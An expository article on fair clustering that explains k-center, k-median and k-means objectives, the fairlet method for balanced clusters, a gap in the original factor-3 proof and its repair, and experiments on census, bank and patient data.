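# Fair clustering: fairlets, balanced groups and proportional fairness

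## Clustering, protected groups and approximation guarantees

Clustering algorithms sort data points into groups of similar points, usually by choosing a small number of centers and assigning every point to one of them. The points often represent people. For example, a bank might sort 100,000 loan applicants into ten segments by income, debt and payment history, then write one loan offer per segment for the typical applicant at its center. Fair clustering is the branch of algorithm design that studies what would make such a grouping fair and how much requiring fairness reduces accuracy.

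This bank could face two different complaints. One is that a segment consists almost entirely of women and gets the worst terms. The bank never gave the algorithm anyone's sex, but income and working history carried much of the same information. The other could come from 15,000 applicants whose center resembles none of them, when another possible center would have suited them all better. With ten centers for 100,000 people, they can argue that their group is large enough to deserve a center, whatever their sex or race.

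*Fair Clustering Through Fairlets* (Chierichetti, Kumar and colleagues, 2018; first presented in 2017) addresses the complaint about the all-female segment with a requirement called balance, under which every cluster must mix the groups in close to set proportions. *Proportionally Fair Clustering* (Chen, Fain and colleagues, 2019) addresses the complaint about the ill-fitting center with proportionality, which requires that no large enough set of people would all prefer another center to the ones they have. Checking balance requires knowing who belongs to which group, but checking proportionality does not.

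### Distances and the three objectives

Clustering requires a measure of distance between points. For loan applicants, someone has to choose that measure, for example by deciding how many dollars of income count as much as one missed payment. The theory requires only that the distance function d be a metric, which means that it is never negative, is zero from a point to itself, is the same in both directions, and satisfies the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z). Under this inequality, going from x to z through y is never shorter than going directly. Most of the guarantees in this field rely on it because it bounds the distance from x to z when x is near y and y is near z.

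Write S for a set of at most k centers and φ(x) for the center to which point x belongs; φ is the assignment. The three standard problems choose S and φ to minimize different totals:

- **k-center:** the largest distance, max d(x, φ(x))
- **k-median:** the sum of distances, Σ d(x, φ(x))
- **k-means:** the sum of squared distances, Σ d(x, φ(x))²

Without further constraints, the best assignment sends each point to its nearest center. A fairness constraint can force some points to a center farther away, so the formulas include the assignment explicitly.

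Take five points on a line, at 0, 1, 2, 5 and 12, and allow a single center anywhere on the line. Each objective has a different favorite location:

| Center at | Largest distance | Sum of distances | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | **16** | 114 |
| 4 | 8 | 18 | **94** |
| 6 | **6** | 22 | 114 |

The points have median 2 and mean 4, and 6 is halfway between the extremes. These centers differ because of the lone point at 12. If that point were at 1,200 instead, the best k-median center would stay at 2, while the best k-means center would move to about 242 and the best k-center location to 600. *Fair Clustering*, a critique of the field by Dickerson, Esmaeili and colleagues (2024), describes k-center as a Rawlsian objective, because only the worst-off point counts, and k-median as a utilitarian one.

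Under either kind of objective, a large group can still get a bad center. Chen and colleagues imagine three equally large sets of homes: a sprawling suburb and, far from it, two dense urban districts close to each other. A city that places three parks to minimize the total distance from homes to their nearest park will put two in the suburb and make the urban districts share the third, because distances within the suburb account for most of the total. Each urban district has a third of the people and could have had its own park.

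### NP-hardness and approximation factors

On a line, an algorithm can find the best clustering quickly because each cluster is an unbroken stretch of points. In a general metric, the obvious method is to try every set of centers, but with 1,000 points and ten centers there are more than 10²³ sets. An exact algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the input is unlikely to exist for any of the three problems. All three are NP-hard, so such an algorithm would yield polynomial-time algorithms for a huge class of problems for which decades of research have found none.

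The k-center problem is NP-hard because an algorithm that solves it can also solve dominating set, a classic NP-hard problem. Given some villages, some of them linked by roads, dominating set asks whether k villages can host clinics so that every other village has a direct road to one of them. To turn this into a k-center problem, let the distance between two villages be 1 if a road links them and 2 otherwise. This is a metric, since any two of these distances add up to at least 2. The optimal k-center cost is then 1 if k suitable villages exist and 2 if they don't.

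Researchers instead look for algorithms that find clusterings with a cost provably close to the optimum. An algorithm has approximation factor α if, on every input, its cost is at most α times the optimal cost. For a randomized algorithm, the bound usually applies to the expected cost. The village example also shows that achieving a factor below 2 for k-center is NP-hard. No cost in that example lies strictly between 1 and 2, so whenever the optimum is 1, such an algorithm would have to return a solution of cost 1 and would therefore solve the clinic problem.

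### Gonzalez's farthest-point rule

Factor 2 is within easy reach, though. In 1985 Teofilo Gonzalez published a greedy rule for k-center that achieves it:

1. Make any point the first center.
2. Find the point that lies farthest from its nearest center so far, and make it the next center.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are k centers, then assign every point to the nearest one.

With k = 2 and the five points above, suppose the rule starts at 0. The farthest point is 12, so the centers are 0 and 12, and the largest distance from a point to its nearest center is 5, for the point at 5. The best possible centers, 2.5 and 12, give a largest distance of 2.5, so the rule is off by exactly a factor of 2. If it had started at 2, the centers would have been 2 and 12 and the largest distance 3.

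To see that it never does worse, let R be the largest distance from any point to its nearest center when the rule stops, and let p be a point at that distance. Each center after the first was the point farthest from the earlier centers when it was chosen. This farthest distance never grows as centers are added, so each new center was at least R from all the earlier ones. The k centers and p therefore make k + 1 points, each at least R from every other. An optimal solution has only k centers, so two of these points must share one. Both lie within the optimal cost OPT of that center, so by the triangle inequality they are at most 2·OPT apart. Hence R ≤ 2·OPT. The argument doesn't depend on Euclidean geometry, and *Coresets for Continuous k-Center in Hyperbolic Space* (2026) uses it unchanged in hyperbolic space.

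The rule is also fast, taking about kn distance computations for n points, because it stores each point's distance to the nearest center so far and updates it after each new choice. Kozma (2026) points out in *The price of incrementality in k-center clustering* that the guarantee holds for every initial stretch of the sequence, so the first three centers of a run for ten are a factor-2 solution for k = 3. Restricting the points to a plane does not help much, since achieving a factor below about 1.822 is still NP-hard. Feder and Greene showed this in 1988, as *On Small Pair Decompositions for Point Sets* (2026) recounts.

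### Reading a factor

An approximation factor is a worst-case bound on a solution's overall cost relative to the optimum. It does not describe typical behavior. The local search for k-median that Chierichetti and colleagues used in their experiments, for example, has a worst-case factor of 5 but does much better in practice. The factor also does not bound any one person's distance from their center. In the run of Gonzalez's rule that starts at 0, the point at 2 ends up at distance 2 from its center, four times its distance of 0.5 in the optimal solution, although the overall cost is only twice the optimum.

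How much a low clustering cost matters depends on the use. If the centers are fire stations, distance is what matters. Dickerson and colleagues stress that the cost is only a proxy for what analysts want when they cluster data to uncover its structure. In that case, a clustering with a slightly higher cost may be more useful.

Still, the factors matter for fair clustering, because many fair algorithms call an ordinary clustering algorithm as a subroutine, and its approximation error carries over to their results. The 2017 fairlet paper relied on the best k-median factor then known, about 2.73. Byrka, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Randomized Rounding for k-Median in General and Euclidean Metrics*, trace the improvement from 6⅔, the first constant factor, to 2 + ε, where ε is any positive constant fixed in advance. In October 2026 several groups proved factors below 2. Byrka and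 colleagues proved a factor of 1.9999, and Buhai, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026), in *A Better-than-2 Approximation for k-Median Part I*, proved one of 1.95. In the same month OpenAI released an algorithm, produced by an internal AI model, with factor 1 + 2/e + ε, which is optimal because achieving anything lower is NP-hard.

A gap remains for k-means. Squared distances do not obey the triangle inequality (the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but those from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2), so the same arguments give weaker guarantees. *Spectral Dual Fitting for k-Means* (2026) gives the 4.9 in the table below, and the Euclidean figures for k-median and k-means come from Byrka and colleagues.

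| Objective | Factor reached, any metric | NP-hard to beat, any metric | Factor reached, Euclidean space |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-center | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| k-median | 1 + 2/e + ε ≈ 1.736 | 1 + 2/e ≈ 1.736 | 1.71955 |
| k-means | 4.9 + ε | 1 + 8/e ≈ 3.943 | 11/3 + ε ≈ 3.667 |

The hardness bounds for k-median and k-means apply to inputs that list the possible centers separately from the points. The Euclidean column allows any number of dimensions. If the dimension is fixed, polynomial-time algorithms for k-median and k-means can get arbitrarily close to the optimum.

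### Protected groups and the 80% rule

A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which law or policy forbids discrimination. In the clustering literature, a point's group is called its color, and a clustering that ignores the groups is called colorblind.

The legal idea behind balance is disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral practice harms one protected group much more than another, regardless of intent. Deliberate discrimination is called disparate treatment. The disparate impact doctrine grew out of the US Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, and Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) formalized it for computer scientists in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*. They also note that disparate impact is not in itself illegal, since an employer can defend a hiring practice as a business necessity.

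Their version generalizes the 80% rule, also known as the four-fifths rule, from US hiring guidelines of 1978. Under EEOC (2024), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's section of the federal regulations, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer picks 4 of 10 male applicants and 3 of 10 female applicants, the ratio is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75, and the employer fails the test. The p% rule replaces 80 with another percentage. The test is only a rough screen, since hiring one more woman would have reversed the result in this example, and the regulation makes exceptions for small numbers. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) objects to treating the threshold as the legal doctrine of disparate impact. The agency now plans to rescind the guidelines, according to National Law Review's *The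 EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026).

Suppose half of the bank's applicants are women and the bank approves or rejects each cluster, or segment, as a whole. If the only approved segment has 22 women for every 28 men, women's approval rate is 22/28, or 79%, of men's, just below the 80% threshold. At 23 women for every 27 men, it is 85%. So if every segment has at least four members of the less common sex for every five of the more common one, the bank passes the 80% rule no matter which segments it approves. This argument works only if the two groups are equal in size and decisions depend on the segment alone, and real lending may satisfy neither condition.

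Chierichetti and colleagues summarize the doctrine as requiring that decisions not explicitly use protected attributes and that their results not differ disproportionately between groups. Their own method fits awkwardly with the first requirement. It has to use the attribute explicitly, because an algorithm that ignores color may well produce clusters of a single color.

### The price of fairness

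Mixing the groups usually makes clusters looser. The price of fairness is the cost of the best fair clustering divided by the cost of the best colorblind one. For example, if two women are at 0 and 1 on a line, two men are at 10 and 11, and k = 2, colorblind k-median pairs the neighbors, for a cost of 1 + 1 = 2. If each cluster must contain as many women as men, the lowest possible cost is 20, which can be achieved by pairing 0 with 10 and 1 with 11, so the price of fairness is 10. With centers at 0 and 11, this pairing assigns the man at 10 to the center ten units away instead of the one next to him.

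Dickerson and colleagues define the price this way, with the fair cost on top, which is the usual convention. Chierichetti and colleagues put the colorblind cost on top, so the same four people would give a price of 1/10, and a smaller number would mean a larger sacrifice. Both optimal costs are NP-hard to compute, so experiments generally compare the outputs of two approximation algorithms, and part of the gap between them may come from the algorithms rather than from fairness.

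## Fairlets for two groups

Chierichetti and colleagues reduce fair clustering to ordinary clustering. They first divide the data into small sets, called fairlets, that each have the required mix of groups. Then they run a standard clustering algorithm on one representative per fairlet and assign the other members to their representative's cluster. If half of a bank's applicants are women, for example, each fairlet can be a pair of one woman and one man, and the bank puts both into the same cluster. The method allows only two groups, labeled red and blue.

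### Balance and fairlets

The balance of a set Y of points is

balance(Y) = min(red points / blue points, blue points / red points).

Balance is 1 if the colors are equally common, 1/2 if one is twice as common as the other, and 0 if one is missing. The balance of a clustering is the lowest balance among its clusters. For a required balance t, the (t, k)-fair center problem asks for k clusters, each with balance at least t, at the lowest possible k-center cost. The (t, k)-fair median problem is the same but uses the k-median cost. In both problems, each cluster's center must be one of the cluster's own points, whereas the centers in the earlier five-point example could be anywhere on the line.

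Merging two clusters that meet the requirement always gives another one that does. A cluster has balance at least t exactly when it has at least t red points per blue point and at least t blue points per red point:

red ≥ t · blue and blue ≥ t · red.

If both inequalities hold for two clusters, adding them up shows that they hold for the union. *FPT Approximations for Fair k-Min-Sum-Radii* (2024) calls constraints with this property mergeable. So if every fairlet has balance at least t, an algorithm can merge them in any way and every resulting cluster will also have balance at least t. Merging can even improve the balance. A cluster of two red points and one blue point has balance 1/2, and so does one with the colors reversed, but their union has balance 1. No clustering can have a higher balance than the whole dataset, though, because merging all its clusters gives the dataset back.

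Suppose the whole dataset has balance b/r, with the fraction in lowest terms. A (b, r)-fairlet decomposition divides it into sets of at most b + r points, each with balance at least b/r. With 400 women and 600 men, the balance is 2/3, and the dataset can be divided into 200 fairlets of two women and three men. With 401 women and 599 men, the numbers have no common divisor greater than 1, so the only fairlet with the full balance contains all 1,000 people. If the required balance is lowered to t = 1/2, everyone fits into 203 mixed pairs and 198 trios of one woman and two men.

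The algorithms of Chierichetti and colleagues work for t = 1 and for t = 1/t′, where t′ is a whole number above 1. A fairlet then has one point of one color and at most t′ of the other. Backurs, Indyk and colleagues (2019) point out in *Scalable Fair Clustering* that when the colors are in a ratio such as 9 to 10, an analyst has to accept a balance of 1/2 or discard points until the colors are equal.

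### When the nearest center is the wrong one

Take red points at 0, 1 and 9 and blue points at 3, 10 and 12, with k = 2. The best colorblind k-center clustering is {0, 1, 3} with center 1 and {9, 10, 12} with center 10. The largest distance from a point to its center is 2, and the balance is 1/2.

If each cluster must have balance 1, one cluster is a red–blue pair and the other contains the remaining four points. The table gives the cost of the whole clustering for each of the nine possible pairs.

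| | Blue 3 | Blue 10 | Blue 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red 0** | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| **Red 1** | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| **Red 9** | 10 | 9 | **7** |

The best choice is {9, 12} and {0, 1, 3, 10}, with 3 as the center of the larger cluster. The price of fairness is therefore 7/2.

This clustering assigns the blue point at 10 to a center seven units away, even though the point at 9, one unit away, can serve as the other center. The left side has two red points and one blue point, so it needs another blue one. The algorithm therefore has to find the assignment as well as the centers, because the centers alone do not determine the clusters.

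Finding the assignment can be hard even when the centers are already fixed, as with a city's existing schools. In *On the cost of essentially fair clusterings*, Bercea, Groß and colleagues (2018) study a general version of the constraint, with a lower and an upper bound on each color's share of a cluster. They prove that for k-center, it is NP-hard to find an assignment to given centers with a radius less than three times the optimum. In practice, the bank also can't place a new applicant by looking up the nearest center, because the right segment depends on the colors of the people already in each one.

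### From fairlets to clusters

Let y be the representative of the fairlet that contains x, and let c be the center that y receives. Since x follows y, the triangle inequality gives

d(x, c) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, c).

For k-center, taking the largest value of each term shows that the final cost is at most the fairlet cost plus the cost of clustering the representatives. The fairlet cost is the largest distance from any point to its representative. For k-median, the same bound holds with sums instead of maxima, provided each representative is counted once for every member of its fairlet. Chierichetti and colleagues state this relation as an equality, but they prove only the upper bound, which is enough for the algorithms.

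In the six-point example, suppose the fairlets are {0, 3}, {1, 10} and {9, 12}. The fairlet cost is 9, the distance from 1 to 10. In the paper, any member can represent its fairlet, and the choice affects the outcome. In the table, Gonzalez's farthest-point rule picks two centers from the representatives, starting with the first one listed.

| Representatives | Centers | Clusters | Bound | Actual cost |
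|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 9 | 0 and 9 | {0, 1, 3, 10}, {9, 12} | 9 + 1 = 10 | 10 |
| 3, 1, 9 | 3 and 9 | {0, 1, 3, 10}, {9, 12} | 9 + 2 = 11 | 7 |
| 3, 10, 12 | 3 and 12 | {0, 3}, {1, 9, 10, 12} | 9 + 2 = 11 | 11 |

The second choice happens to give the optimal fair clustering. In the third, the point at 10 stays with its neighbors, and the point at 1 is assigned to the distant center instead. Then moving each center to the best point in its cluster would lower the first cost to 7 and the third to 8.

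### Pairing equal numbers of red and blue points

When the colors are equally common and t = 1, the fairlets are red–blue pairs, and a fairlet decomposition is what graph theorists call a perfect matching. For k-center, only the longest distance within a pair matters, so the algorithm looks for a matching that makes it as short as possible:

1. Choose a threshold τ from the list of all red–blue distances.
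2. Link every red point to every blue point at distance τ or less.
3. Check with a standard matching algorithm whether the links allow everyone to be in a pair.
4. Find the smallest τ that works by binary search.

In the example, the red points at 0 and 1 cannot both be paired with the blue point at 3, so one of them needs a partner at 10 or 12. The shortest such distance is 9, from 1 to 10. The other pairs are then {0, 3} and {9, 12}, and all three pairs are the fairlets used above.

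OPT denotes the lowest cost of any clustering with the required balance. For the first step, Chierichetti and colleagues assert in their Lemma 8 that the fairlet cost is at most OPT. They argue that every fair clustering breaks down into fairlets, so the lowest fairlet cost cannot exceed the cost of the clustering. The second step, which applies Gonzalez's rule to the representatives, has a cost of at most 2·OPT by the same argument as in the colorblind case. Adding the two bounds gives the approximation factor of 3 that Chierichetti and colleagues state for balance 1.

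### The gap in the proof of factor 3

Lemma 8 fails in the six-point example, where the fairlet cost is 9 and OPT is 7. The points at 1 and 10 belong to the same optimal cluster, whose center is at 3. They lie 2 and 7 units from the center on opposite sides, so they are 9 units apart. In general, two points in a cluster can be up to twice its radius apart.

Dividing data into more clusters normally lowers the cost, which makes the lemma sound plausible. In colorblind clustering, adding a cluster never has to raise the cost, since one can always split off a single point that isn't a center. In balanced clustering, the smallest piece one can split off is a pair, and the pair may lose the center that was halfway between its members. In the example, the best balanced clustering with exactly three clusters has a cost of 9, more than the best one with two.

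The fairlet cost is still at most 2·OPT, because the algorithm could always pair up points within the optimal clusters. The second step adds another 2·OPT, so the plain matching guarantees only a factor of 4. Bercea and colleagues published this correction in an appendix in 2018.

This loss can occur. Put red points at 0, 1, 4 and 5 and blue points at 2, 2, 3 and 5, with k = 2. The clusters {0, 1, 2, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 5} are balanced and have cost 1, with centers at 1 and 4. The blue points nearest to the red point at 0 are 2 units away, so the smallest workable threshold is 2. At that threshold, the matching algorithm may return the pairs 0–2, 1–3, 4–2 and 5–5. If the representatives are 0, 1, 2 and 5 and Gonzalez's rule starts at 0, it picks 0 and 5 as centers. The representative at 2 joins the center at 0, and its partner at 4 must be assigned to the same center, four units away. Moving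 that center to 2 afterwards would cut the cost to 2, but the proof of factor 3 does not use this step.

Bercea and colleagues also repair the algorithm. They let any data point represent a pair, including one outside it. The cost of pairing a red point r with a blue point b is then

w(r, b) = min over all data points x of max(d(r, x), d(b, x)).

If r and b share an optimal cluster, its center is within OPT of both, so w(r, b) ≤ OPT. The best matching under these costs therefore satisfies the inequality that Lemma 8 was meant to establish, which restores the factor of 3. In the six-point example, the point 3 can represent the pair {1, 10}, which lowers the fairlet cost from 9 to 7, exactly OPT. In the eight-point example, the same unlucky pairs now give a cost of at most 3.

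The repair has two drawbacks. Finding the best representative for every red–blue pair takes time proportional to n³, which becomes the slowest part of the algorithm. Also, a point may represent a pair it doesn't belong to, so it could become the center of one cluster while being a member of another. Arutyunova, Fast and colleagues (2026), in *Exact ratio preservation via outliers for fair k-center clustering*, prevent this by keeping a center's fairlet with it once the algorithm picks that center, and no longer allowing its partner to become a center. They prove that the factor is still 3.

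Few readers would learn of the problem from later papers. *FPT Approximations for Fair k-Min-Sum-Radii* still credits the 2017 paper with factor 3. Arutyunova and colleagues do too, and they present the repaired version as a slight modification of the original. Anyone who implements the algorithm as first published gets the weaker guarantee.

No polynomial-time algorithm can approximate fair k-center within a factor below 2 unless P = NP, because the same limit holds for colorblind k-center, which reduces to it. Replacing each point in a colorblind problem with one red and one blue copy at the same location turns every colorblind clustering into a balanced one with the same radius. An algorithm for the fair version would therefore achieve the same approximation factor on the original problem.

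### Minimum-cost flow for balance 1/t′

If the requirement is only 1/t′, a fairlet can have one point of one color and up to t′ of the other. A matching algorithm cannot find such groups directly, so Chierichetti and colleagues use minimum-cost flow. In a flow problem, units travel from supply nodes to demand nodes along one-way links, each with a capacity and a cost per unit. Fast algorithms can meet all the demands at the lowest total cost, without splitting units if all supplies, demands and capacities are whole numbers.

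For a threshold τ, the network works as follows:

- Every blue point starts with one unit, and every red point needs one.
- A source can give each blue point up to t′ − 1 additional units, and a sink can take up to t′ − 1 surplus units from each red point.
- Sending a unit from a blue point to a red one costs 1 if they are at most τ apart and is otherwise forbidden by an infinite cost.
- Units that the points do not need go straight from the source to the sink for free.

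Each point also has t′ copies in the network, each carrying at most one unit of flow, so no point can send or receive more than t′ units. The minimum-cost flow therefore uses as few red–blue links as possible while giving every point between one and t′ links.

Such a flow always yields fairlets. If it linked a red and a blue point that both had other links, removing the link between them would reduce the cost by one unit and leave both connected to other points, so the flow could not have had minimum cost. Every connected group must therefore be a star, with one hub and between 1 and t′ partners of the other color, and its balance is at least 1/t′. The hub can be either color, which matters because the color that is rarer overall may be more common in some of the optimal clusters.

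For the six points and t′ = 2, the smallest workable threshold is 3, the distance from the red point at 0 to its nearest blue point. The flow links the point at 3 to those at 0 and 1, and the point at 9 to those at 10 and 12. With k = 2, each fairlet becomes a cluster, and the cost is 3 with the hubs as centers. The best colorblind solution has the same clusters and already had balance 1/2, so moving the centers to 1 and 10 gives the optimal cost of 2.

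Splitting each optimal cluster into stars bounds the cost in general. A hub and its partner share a cluster, so they are at most 2·OPT apart, and a threshold of 2·OPT is always enough. Gonzalez's rule adds another 2·OPT, for a total factor of 4. The 2017 flow analysis includes the doubling that Lemma 8 leaves out, and the stated factor of 4 holds.

### The k-median factors

For k-median with balance 1, the algorithm chooses the perfect matching with the lowest total distance. Here the fairlet cost is at most OPT, because if r and b belong to an optimal cluster with center c, then d(r, b) ≤ d(r, c) + d(b, c), and the right-hand side is what the two points contribute to the optimal cost. Running the best k-median algorithm of the time, which had a factor of 1 + √3 + ε, on the representatives gives the stated total of 2 + √3 + ε, or about 3.73.

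This total also needs care because each representative stands for two points. Suppose every pair has one member at its cluster's center and the other one unit away. The optimal total distance is then one unit per pair. If the far members are the representatives, each counts twice, and the same centers give a total of two units per pair. Backurs and colleagues let any member represent its fairlet, so they prove a weaker bound of 1 + 2β for pairs that form an optimal decomposition, where β is the approximation factor of the k-median algorithm. With β = 1 + √3 + ε, this is about 6.46. Bercea and colleagues instead cluster all the points without regard to color, then assign each fairlet to the center of one of its members. This gives a bound of 2 + β, or about 4.73 for the same β.

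For pairs, assigning both members to the center of whichever one is closer to its own colorblind center achieves the stated factor. Let the members' distances to their own colorblind centers be p ≤ q, and let the pair be ℓ apart. Their distances to the shared center then sum to at most p + (p + ℓ) ≤ p + q + ℓ. Summed over all pairs, this bound equals the total distance in the colorblind clustering plus the length of the matching, which is at most (β + 1)·OPT. With the k-median factor of about 1.736 reached in October 2026, the guarantee for balance 1 improves to about 2.74.

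For balance 1/t′, a hub may have t′ partners. Its distance to the optimal center can then count t′ times in the fairlet cost, which may therefore reach t′·OPT. The stated factor is t′ + 1 + √3 + ε. Oddly, a looser balance requirement gives a weaker guarantee, about 4.73 for balance 1/2 but 12.73 for balance 1/10. Applying the analysis by Bercea and colleagues to these fairlets replaces t′ with 2t′.

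| Objective | Required balance | Factor stated in 2017 | Factor supported by proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-center | 1 | 3 | 4 as published, 3 after the repair |
| k-center | 1/t′ | 4 | 4 |
| k-median | 1 | 2 + √3 + ε | 2 + √3 + ε with the rule above |
| k-median | 1/t′ | t′ + 1 + √3 + ε | 2t′ + 1 + √3 + ε with the assignment rule of Bercea and colleagues |

### Why the best fairlets are hard to find

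Perfect matchings give the best possible pairs in polynomial time. For larger fairlets, Chierichetti and colleagues prove that finding the decomposition with the lowest k-median cost is NP-hard for every fixed t′ ≥ 3, and that the (1/t′, k)-fair median problem is also NP-hard.

Their proof starts from a graph problem that Kirkpatrick and Hell studied in 1978. Given villages connected by roads, the problem is to decide whether the villages can be divided into groups of t′ so that each group has a village with direct roads to all the others in it. They turn this into a fair clustering problem by creating one red point per village and one blue point per group. Two red points are at distance 1 if a road links their villages and 2 otherwise. All distances involving a blue point are 2, and k is the number of groups.

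Every cluster must contain a blue point, and there are only k blue points, so each cluster has exactly one. A balance of 1/t′ then limits each cluster to t′ red points, and since every red point must be assigned, each cluster has exactly t′. If one of the cluster's villages has roads to all the others, making it the center costs 1 for each of the other t′ − 1 red points and 2 for the blue point, or t′ + 1 in total. Otherwise, the cluster costs at least t′ + 2. The whole clustering can therefore cost (t′ + 1)k only if the desired grouping of villages exists, so an algorithm that found the best clustering would also determine whether that grouping exists.

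The same clusters are also the fairlets, so the method is hard from its first step, before it runs a standard clustering algorithm. For t′ = 2, the groups would be pairs of villages joined by a road. Finding those pairs is a matching problem that can be solved quickly, so this proof starts at t′ = 3.

### Leaving out surplus points

The exact methods are of little use when no clustering into smaller groups can reproduce the overall ratio of colors. Arutyunova and colleagues give the example of 999 red points and 1,001 blue ones. They solve this by leaving out a few points of the more common color. For a target of one red point per t blue points, each red point becomes the hub of a fairlet, and a flow algorithm selects t blue points for each hub. The remaining blue points stay outside the clustering. With 100 red and 201 blue points, dropping one blue point gives an exact ratio of 1 to 2.

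The k-center algorithm of Arutyunova and colleagues guarantees a radius at most four times the optimum, and they give an example that reaches this bound even with one cluster and a target ratio of 1 to 1. The algorithm chooses centers only from the red points. Choosing from all the retained points can double the factor to 8, because the algorithm may retain blue points that the optimal solution leaves out, and Gonzalez's rule tends to pick remote points as centers.

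Leaving people out is acceptable if the clusters are only used to describe the data. It would not suit the bank, because an applicant without a segment would get no offer.

### Experiments on patients, bank clients and census records

Chierichetti and colleagues tested their algorithms on samples from three public datasets, always requiring a balance of 1/2. They compared Gonzalez's rule for k-center and a local search for k-median with the fair version of each, using 3 to 20 clusters.

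| Dataset | Records | Attributes include | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes: hospital patients in the US | 1,000 | age, time in hospital | men and women |
| Bank: phone marketing in Portugal | 1,000 | age, account balance, duration | married and not married |
| Census: US residents in 1994 | 600 | age, education, capital gain, weekly hours, survey weight | men and women |

The colorblind clusterings were badly balanced, and their balance got worse as the number of clusters, k, grew. In four of the six combinations of dataset and objective, the balance fell to 0 for larger k, meaning at least one cluster had only one color. For k-median on the Bank data, three clusters had only one color from k = 12 onward. The fair algorithms kept the required balance at every k. On Diabetes they exceeded it, reaching about 0.8 according to Backurs and colleagues.

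Balance made the clusterings more expensive, and as k grew, the cost of the fair ones leveled off near the cost of the fairlets. Backurs and colleagues read the k-median figures for k = 20 off the published plots:

| Dataset | Fairlet cost | Fair clustering cost |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 9,836 | 9,909 |
| Bank | 546,000 | 555,000 |
| Census | 35.9 million | 36.5 million |

The two costs are within 2% of each other in every case. Adding centers brings the representatives closer to a center but does not reduce the distances within fairlets, so those distances set a lower limit on the fair clustering's cost. The colorblind cost has no such limit, so the measured price of fairness keeps rising with k.

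The fairlet cost in these experiments is not a lower bound on the cost of the optimal fair clustering, although Chierichetti and colleagues describe it as one. For k-center, the six-point example shows this, and so do later measurements. When Arutyunova and colleagues reran the 2017 method on Census samples, after randomly discarding surplus points to equalize the groups, they reported a clustering cost of 1.599 at k = 20, below the fairlet cost of 1.620. For k-median, the flow finds only approximately optimal fairlets when t′ is 2. Using a faster decomposition, Backurs and colleagues produced a fair clustering of 1,000 Diabetes records at a cost of 4,149, less than half the supposed lower bound, although the two samples may have differed. Much of the cost in the 2017 plots therefore came from the particular fairlets the algorithm found, so the plots overstate how much balance itself raises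 the cost.

Another weakness of the Census experiment is that it did not rescale the attributes, so it mostly grouped people by survey weight, the number of residents each record represents. The total distance of 36.5 million for 600 people averages about 60,000 per person. Age, years of education and weekly hours differ by at most about 100 between any two people, so nearly all of this distance must come from capital gains and survey weight. Arutyunova and colleagues rescaled every attribute to a common range before clustering because the original ranges differ so much.

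## Fairlets for large datasets and other kinds of clustering

The matching and flow algorithms of 2017 work with pairs of one red and one blue point. A common test dataset from the 1990 US census has 2.46 million records, about half of them for women, so coloring the records by sex gives about 1.5 trillion such pairs. For n points, listing the distances takes time proportional to n², and solving the matching or flow problem takes even longer. Backurs and colleagues replaced this step with one that takes about d·n·log n operations, where d is the number of coordinates per point. Their algorithm sorts the points into a tree and compares only the numbers of red and blue points in each branch.

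### Pairing points in a tree

To build the tree, the algorithm puts a box around the data, shifts it by a random amount and cuts it into equal cells. It then cuts each nonempty cell in the same way until the points are separated. The cells are the nodes of the tree, and each cell's parent is the cell it was cut from. The tree distance between two points depends only on the smallest cell that contains both. Points that share a small cell are close together, so the algorithm tries to form fairlets in the smallest cells possible.

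Take the six points from the earlier example, red at 0, 1 and 9 and blue at 3, 10 and 12, with a required balance of 1. Suppose the box runs from 0 to 16 and every cut halves a cell. The cells of length 2 contain only one color each, so the first pairs form in cells of length 4.

| Cell | Points available | Pair formed | Passed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | red 0, red 1, blue 3 | {0, 3} | red 1 |
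| 8 to 12 | red 9, blue 10 | {9, 10} | none |
| 12 to 16 | blue 12 | none | blue 12 |
| 8 to 16 | blue 12 | none | blue 12 |
| 0 to 16 | red 1, blue 12 | {1, 12} | none |

The pairs have a total length of 3 + 1 + 11 = 15, and no other pairing has a lower total. A different pairing would reduce the longest length from 11 to 9, but Backurs and colleagues designed the method for k-median, where only the total matters.

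The published algorithm works through the cells from the top down, calculating how many points it must remove from each subcell to leave the rest balanced. It groups the removed points into fairlets, then repeats the process inside the subcells. The choice of points is arbitrary, so it might remove point 10 instead of point 12 from the right half, and the total here would still be 15.

If the required balance is below 1, the surplus points must also form a balanced set. For balance 1/2, the algorithm removes one red point from a subcell with five red points and two blue ones. If the surplus from the other subcells is also all red, the algorithm has to take some blue points from subcells that would stay balanced without them.

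### What the tree costs in accuracy

Two nearby points are far apart in the tree if a boundary between large cells separates them, but the random shift makes this unlikely. A grid with cells of side L separates two points at distance x with probability at most about √d·x/L. If it does, their tree distance is about √d·L. Each level of the tree therefore adds about d·x to the expected tree distance. With about log n levels, the expected tree distance is about d·log n times the true distance.

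For a required balance of b/r, the expected cost of the fairlets is within a factor of O(d·(r⁸ + b⁸)·log n) of the optimum, where O(·) omits a constant factor. If α is this factor and β is the factor of the k-median algorithm that clusters the representatives, the total factor is α + (r + b)·β, as Backurs and colleagues prove. As with pairs, each representative counts once for every member of its fairlet, here up to r + b times. If each representative counted only once, clustering them would cost no more than clustering all the data, so the repeats multiply that cost by at most r + b.

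The eighth powers make this guarantee weak in practice, and the proof requires cutting each side of a cell into many more pieces than the two used in the experiments. Still, the measured costs were mostly lower than the 2017 method's. The cost comparisons below use samples of 600 or 1,000 records, while the times are for clustering the full datasets with k = 20.

| Dataset | Fairlet cost compared with 2017 | Clustering cost compared with 2017 | Full dataset | Time |
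|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | −70% | −58% | 101,765 | 14 s |
| Bank | −4% | +9% | 4,520 | 8 s |
| Census 1994 | −36% | −34% | 32,560 | 14 s |
| Census 1990 | – | – | 2,458,285 | 750 s |

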